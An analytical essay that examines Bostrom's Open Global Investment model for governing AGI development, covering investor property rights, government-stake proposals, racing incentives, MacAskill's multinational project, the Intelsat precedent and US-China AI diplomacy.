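The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects property rights by requiring due process and just compensation when the government takes property. Congress cannot override it with an ordinary statute, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce it. Bostrom infers that shares may be a more secure basis for foreign participation than a treaty, and adds that a project could use both.

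The inference is reasonable for money but not for votes or control, because the amendment promises only compensation. The government could lawfully buy out every foreign shareholder at a fair price and own all of AGI Corp. A country that had invested to gain a say over AGI would be left with cash. If the shares were valued just before AGI arrived, that payment could also be far below what they would soon be worth. Still, having to pay would deter the government somewhat, given the current valuations of leading developers.

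One of Bostrom's own examples shows that the Fifth Amendment can provide compensation long after a seizure without returning the property. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the US military seized the land in 1876–77 after gold was discovered there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux about $100 million. Bostrom presents this as a broken treaty, but the Court based the award on the Fifth Amendment. The Sioux have refused the money, which has grown to roughly $2 billion with interest, because they want the land.

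Foreign owners are also more exposed than Americans because the Trading with the Enemy Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act have allowed the US government to freeze or seize foreign assets during security crises, though often subject to court review. A freeze could end a shareholder's influence without the government buying the shares, and the threat would be greatest for the rival powers that Bostrom hopes to reassure.

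### What the Supreme Court decided about gold clauses

Bostrom also argues that the United States has rarely overridden private property rights. The exceptions he lists include the cancellation of gold clauses, contract terms that promised payment in gold or its value, during the Great Depression. He misdescribes *Perry v. United States* when he writes that the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in that case by five votes to four.

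*Perry v. United States* (1935), a US Supreme Court case, concerned a government bond with a clause promising payment in gold coin. Congress had voided such clauses, and the government had reduced the gold content of the dollar. The bondholder, John Perry, asked for $1.69 in currency for every dollar of the bond, but the Treasury would pay only the face value. The Court held that Congress had acted unconstitutionally when it cancelled the clause in the government's own bonds. If Congress could do this, the Court reasoned, the credit of the United States would be "an illusory pledge". But Perry recovered nothing beyond the face value, because he had not shown any loss of buying power and the Court thought the sum he demanded would enrich him unjustly.

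Bostrom's description fits a companion case, *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*, which concerned gold clauses in private contracts. In a later case about railway bonds, the US Supreme Court rejected a Fifth Amendment challenge to the same measure, holding that private parties cannot restrict Congress's powers by contract.

In *Perry v. United States*, the Supreme Court treated the government's own contracts as more binding than private ones, so under OGI a formal government contract with AGI Corp's investors might protect them better than a speech or a clause in the company's charter. But *Perry* was about government borrowing, and courts might not extend it to a promise not to nationalise. The case also shows that an investor can win on principle and still receive no compensation. Justice McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters, warned that the government's measures would bring about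 "confiscation of property rights and repudiation of national obligations".

### Whether a government can make credible promises

The reader who objected that OGI would not suit China pointed to weak property law, interference by the Communist Party and the state in courts and companies, and less independent corporate governance. Bostrom replies that a Chinese project without reliable rights for investors would not count as OGI, but this leaves open whether China could ever offer such rights. He says he understands Chinese politics even less than the politics of AI elsewhere.

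The United States may not be able to make credible promises either. Bostrom replies that strong demand for American financial products, such as government bonds, suggests that investors still expect the country to honour its commitments. But a government that defaults on its bonds pays more the next time it borrows, whereas one that seized the first AGI might become so rich and powerful that it no longer needed foreign investors.

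American politicians have shown more interest in public ownership since Bostrom wrote. In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A month later, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) cited a newspaper report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the other leading AI companies do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

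OGI allows governments to own shares, so a company could voluntarily give the American government 5% of its stock. But if the company issued new shares to do this, every existing shareholder's stake would shrink by 5%, including stakes held abroad, while the gains would go to the American government. A company that needs the government's goodwill may also find it hard to refuse.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something much closer to expropriation. His bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, and would give the federal government half of each leading company, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). An independent commission would vote the shares to block decisions it thought harmful to Americans, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to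 Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also calls for the government to have equal representation at each company. This would blur the double veto, because the government would hold power within the company as well as over it.

Moving the company's legal home abroad might not help investors escape the tax. Thomson Reuters notes in *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* that the bill specifies when a foreign corporation would count as "inverted", meaning relocated in this way.

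According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further and calls for the government to take over the companies outright. But foreign shareholders might fare worse under Sanders's tax than under nationalisation, because a government that nationalises a company owes its owners compensation, whereas American courts seldom treat a tax as a taking of property. Courts might make an exception for a tax that took half the stock of a few large companies. If they did not, the shareholders would lose half their claim on the profits without compensation.

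## Rival projects, racing and the case for a ban on outside development

Bostrom wants rival countries to trust their shares in an American AGI company partly because he hopes this will make them race less. A country that gains nothing if the United States reaches AGI first has a strong reason to try to get there first itself. If it owns part of the leading project, it shares in the profits and has some say through its votes, so it loses less by coming second. It may then put less money and urgency into its own project, and it has less reason to sabotage the American one. Its political and economic elites who have invested their own money also have a personal reason to want restraint.

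### How far shares would reduce racing

Bostrom admits that at present this is "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AI efforts". The host government might restrict foreign sales of the best systems, because AGI could help plan military operations, run drones, develop weapons and attack computer networks. Rapid economic growth could also lead to military superiority. A rival could therefore collect its dividends and still become much less secure. China might keep its own project going even if it fully trusted the United States to respect its property.

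Bostrom claims only that rivals would have an even stronger reason to race against a national project or a privately held company than against an open global investment project. But he thinks owning shares might persuade rivals not to race if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of misaligned superintelligence.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a rival government values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. It values an American victory at 50 if it owns shares and 30 if it doesn't. If it holds back, it has a 20% chance of winning, the United States has a 75% chance, and there is a 5% chance of catastrophe. If it races, its chance of winning rises to 40%, but the chance of catastrophe rises too. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

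| Chance of catastrophe if the rival races | Does it own shares? | Value of racing | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | 53.5 | 42.5 |
| 15% | Yes | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| 45% | No | 44.5 | 42.5 |
| 45% | Yes | 47.5 | 57.5 |

When racing is only moderately dangerous, shares reduce the advantage of racing from 11 points to 5, but the rival still races. With shares, the rival decides not to race when racing is very dangerous. This result depends on how much the rival values the shares, and a government that mainly fears American domination may not value dividends highly.

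The rival in this example keeps its shares even if it races. If racing meant losing them, it would hold back in the less dangerous case too, because holding back would be worth 57.5 to it and racing 53.5. In Bostrom's worked example, AGI Corp might impose a milder condition of this kind by selling the shares with extra votes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Letting the company cancel a rival's shares would be harder to reconcile with OGI, which depends on investors trusting that they will keep what they buy.

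It is also uncertain how much racing there is to prevent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. If they are right, OGI-1 could do harm as well as good. Foreign shareholding might reassure China, but China might well see a government campaign to give AGI Corp a big lead as the start of a race.

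### Why a lead matters, and how OGI-1 could protect it

A lead gives a developer time to pause and test its safeguards. A developer nine months ahead of its nearest competitor can stop for several months and still be first, but one that is only three weeks ahead loses its lead if it pauses for a month.

Bostrom explains how OGI-1 could protect a lead by copying the methods of an exclusive project. The United States could require a licence for frontier AI development and give one only to AGI Corp. It could force competitors to merge with the company, press other countries to ban their own projects, and use its influence over the chip supply chain to hold back those that refused. These measures would make AGI Corp a monopoly whose shares anyone could buy. Bostrom thinks a government would have roughly the same options under OGI as under a Manhattan-style project.

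Licences and mergers would work only within American jurisdiction. Abroad, the United States would depend on diplomatic pressure and chip controls, which it already uses against China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own, and Bessent thought it was probably many years behind. That week the Commerce Department also moved to restrict the chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres overseas. Such controls can slow a rival down, but they also encourage it to build a chip industry that the United States cannot cut off. They are also hard to reconcile with inviting that rival to become a partner in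 American AGI.

A lead also helps only if those who have it are willing to slow down and give up some of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an influential essay on AGI and national security in 2024, argued that the United States should race ahead so that it would have time to slow down later and make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that China might attack before the United States had finished, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. OGI-1 partly addresses the first point, because the company could pause without waiting for the government to agree. But it would have to overrule any shareholders who wanted quick profits.

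### The case against a joint government project

A project run by several governments would still need a ban on outside development to secure a monopoly, though it may seem more naturally suited to one. A very large project would absorb much of the world's computing power and talent, but Bostrom doubts that any version feasible today would be big enough to gain a commanding lead.

He also objects that such projects would be slow to set up, need large sums from governments, be unwelcome to existing AI companies and have trouble keeping secrets.

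The history of Intelsat gives some idea of the delay. Talks began after August 1962, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in 1964, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The countries moved quickly by keeping the group small and postponing the harder questions. Negotiations on permanent terms started in 1969, and the terms took effect only in 1973. Even two years could be too long if AGI is close. The companies that would take part in OGI already exist, though the treaties that Bostrom would ideally add to protect their investors would also take time.

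Events since 2025 have favoured Bostrom's position on funding. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $156 billion in their 2026 share offerings, without asking governments to pay for a joint project. Costs could still outgrow private funding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that allies could share the burden, as they did for the F-35 fighter, whose initial research and development cost $400 billion. But the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

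Existing companies would probably resist a joint project, as Bostrom expects. The project would either use public money to compete with them or offer them contract work, which they would find less attractive than running their own AGI projects.

Bostrom's objection about secrecy is weaker when the alternative is a company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* ranks a national project first for security, a US-led allied project second and a private project last. It reported in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop organised cybercriminals or disloyal employees. That finding may be out of date, and the ranking is one author's judgement. But the ranking suggests that his worry about staff from many countries is a stronger argument for a national project than for OGI. In the same ranking, the allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness,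 and last for feasibility.

### Would rivals give way to an American company?

Bostrom's most important reply to supporters of a joint monopoly is that any change big enough to make one possible might also make rivals give way to an American company. If so, an exclusive joint project has no special advantage.

Whether this works depends on what has changed. In one scenario Bostrom mentions, an American company has such a large lead that competing with it is obviously futile. Rivals would then have little to lose by giving up, whoever owned the leading project. Shares would at least give them something in return.

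The argument is less convincing if countries give up racing because they fear misaligned AI. That fear would give China a reason to want everyone to stop, but not to trust an American company or the government that regulates it. China might insist on inspectors, a share in decisions and a way to shut the project down. Governments could try to add these to OGI, but they would then have to negotiate much the same agreement as for a joint project, and OGI would lose its advantage in speed.

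Bostrom concedes that China or another important country might close its own projects for an intergovernmental one but not for an American company, even if it could invest as an equal and had assurances that the US government would not interfere with the company. This concession matters a lot for anyone who thinks only one AGI project should exist, because an intergovernmental project might then be the only one for which other countries would agree to close their own.

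### MacAskill's design for an exclusive project

In his January 2026 sketch for Forethought, William MacAskill describes such a project in detail. He compares it with regulated private development in general, not with OGI. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and he considers the other four essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. The project would hire one or more companies to do the technical work.

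Members would agree not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations outside the project without the project's permission. This threshold is a thousand times higher than the one in the older MAGIC proposal, and the project could change it as algorithms improved. Anyone seeking permission would have to accept oversight to check that the new model could not automate much of AI research.

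MacAskill divides ownership as follows.

| Owner | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing, including non-members | 10% | Apparently none for non-members |
| Later members, including companies and individuals | 23% | Countries only |

Private investors could share in the profits, as under OGI, but would have no say in decisions. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

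The second condition is the real limit on American power. If private investors bought all of the last 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold at least 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, enough to reach two-thirds without any other country. MacAskill's draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote, not the founders' consent, so it would give the allies no veto if votes were counted this way.

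The design ties rewards to restraint more firmly than OGI does. A country outside the project would be in good standing only if it verifiably stayed below the training threshold and did not attack members. Countries in good standing would share 10% of the project's equity and receive limited access to its models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose all of this and be shut out of AI-related trade. The equity alone would not tempt a great power. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population, so China would receive about 0.9% if every country qualified. In Bostrom's example, China could buy up to 20% of AGI Corp.

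MacAskill prefers this to regulated private development mainly because it is more likely to produce a monopoly, which would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He also expects governments to protect the technology better than companies would.

He calls his preference tentative because the arrangement would be very unusual, its bureaucracy might make poor decisions, and centralising development could lead to abuses of power and less innovation. He thinks the United States is more likely to join if its leaders expect AI to start improving itself very quickly, but he thinks they will more likely see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. His plan therefore depends on political opinion changing, much as Bostrom says of joint monopolies in general.

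### How Intelsat's near-monopoly ended

Intelsat's record gives some support to both MacAskill and Bostrom. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the interim rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. The most important decisions needed a further 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some European members. The rules also barred separate regional systems. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, according to Forethought's history, and its Soviet rival stayed small.

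Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and created a procedure for setting up separate systems. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share control of a strategic technology in which it has a large lead. But the United States had a special reason to share control then, because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. European governments joined partly because they lacked the technology to build a rival system, and members set up their own satellites once they could. China already has its own AI developers, so an AGI project might not have the same head start. A ten-year monopoly might still be long enough if the dangerous period is short.

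Intelsat was also more like OGI than the contrast between companies and governments suggests. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system for its first 15 years. Congress had provided for COMSAT's creation, the public could buy half of its shares, and its stock market flotation raised $200 million. Governments could likewise have a publicly traded AGI company work for an international project, though they would have to agree on who could overrule its directors.

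### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have engaged more on AI since Bostrom wrote, but they are still far from a joint project or a ban. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

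Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

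These agreements cover discussion, incidents and military use, but they do not limit the size of training runs or commit either country to stop developing frontier AI. It is unclear whether any government now backs a joint project to build AGI. Ursula von der Leyen came close in 2024 when she supported a "CERN for AI", but supporting one does not mean asking members to shut down their own companies. For now, this supports Bostrom's view that an exclusive project including both the United States and China is a remote prospect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further and calls a joint US-China project neither feasible nor desirable.

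A ban would also require checks on compliance. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a limit could last, because better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if a ban failed, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. OGI would allow such research, as would the other models.

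### The objection that nobody should build AGI

Some critics reject all of these projects. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that no AGI is currently safe and that people who understand the danger should unite to shut down frontier development. The commenter would refuse to risk human extinction even for a 99% chance of a wonderful future, because extinction is permanent and most people have not consented to the risk. The commenter also thought governments had workable ways to stop AGI, while nobody knew a workable way to align it.

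Bostrom's paper takes no position on whether anyone should build AGI, but in his reply he defended taking the risk. Without AGI, people alive today can expect to live a few more decades at most. Because aligned AGI might extend their lives enormously, he thinks AGI could greatly raise their life expectancy even if the chance of alignment were quite small. He added that AI is more likely to be aligned than to be shut down.

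His reasoning can be illustrated with someone who has 40 years left to live. Suppose AGI will arrive in five years and will either kill everyone or give each person another 1,000 years. If *p* is the chance that it is aligned, the person can expect to live 5 + 1,000*p* years with AGI, which is more than the 40 years without it whenever *p* is above 3.5%.

The calculation counts only the lives of people who already exist, and the commenter objected that it ignores what the end of humanity would mean. It also compares AGI soon with no AGI at all, although many people who want a halt would accept AGI once it was safe. If waiting ten more years raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 60%, the same person's life expectancy would rise from 505 years to 615, minus something for the chance of dying during the wait. A young person might therefore prefer to wait even on Bostrom's terms, though a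 very old person might not.

OGI could make a halt harder. Bostrom expects influential shareholders to oppose a seizure of the company, and they would have the same financial reason to oppose a ban on its work. Under OGI-N, a worldwide halt would also require every leading company to stop, or every host government to make its company stop. An exclusive project could halt frontier development among its members with a single decision, if the governments in charge were willing to make it.
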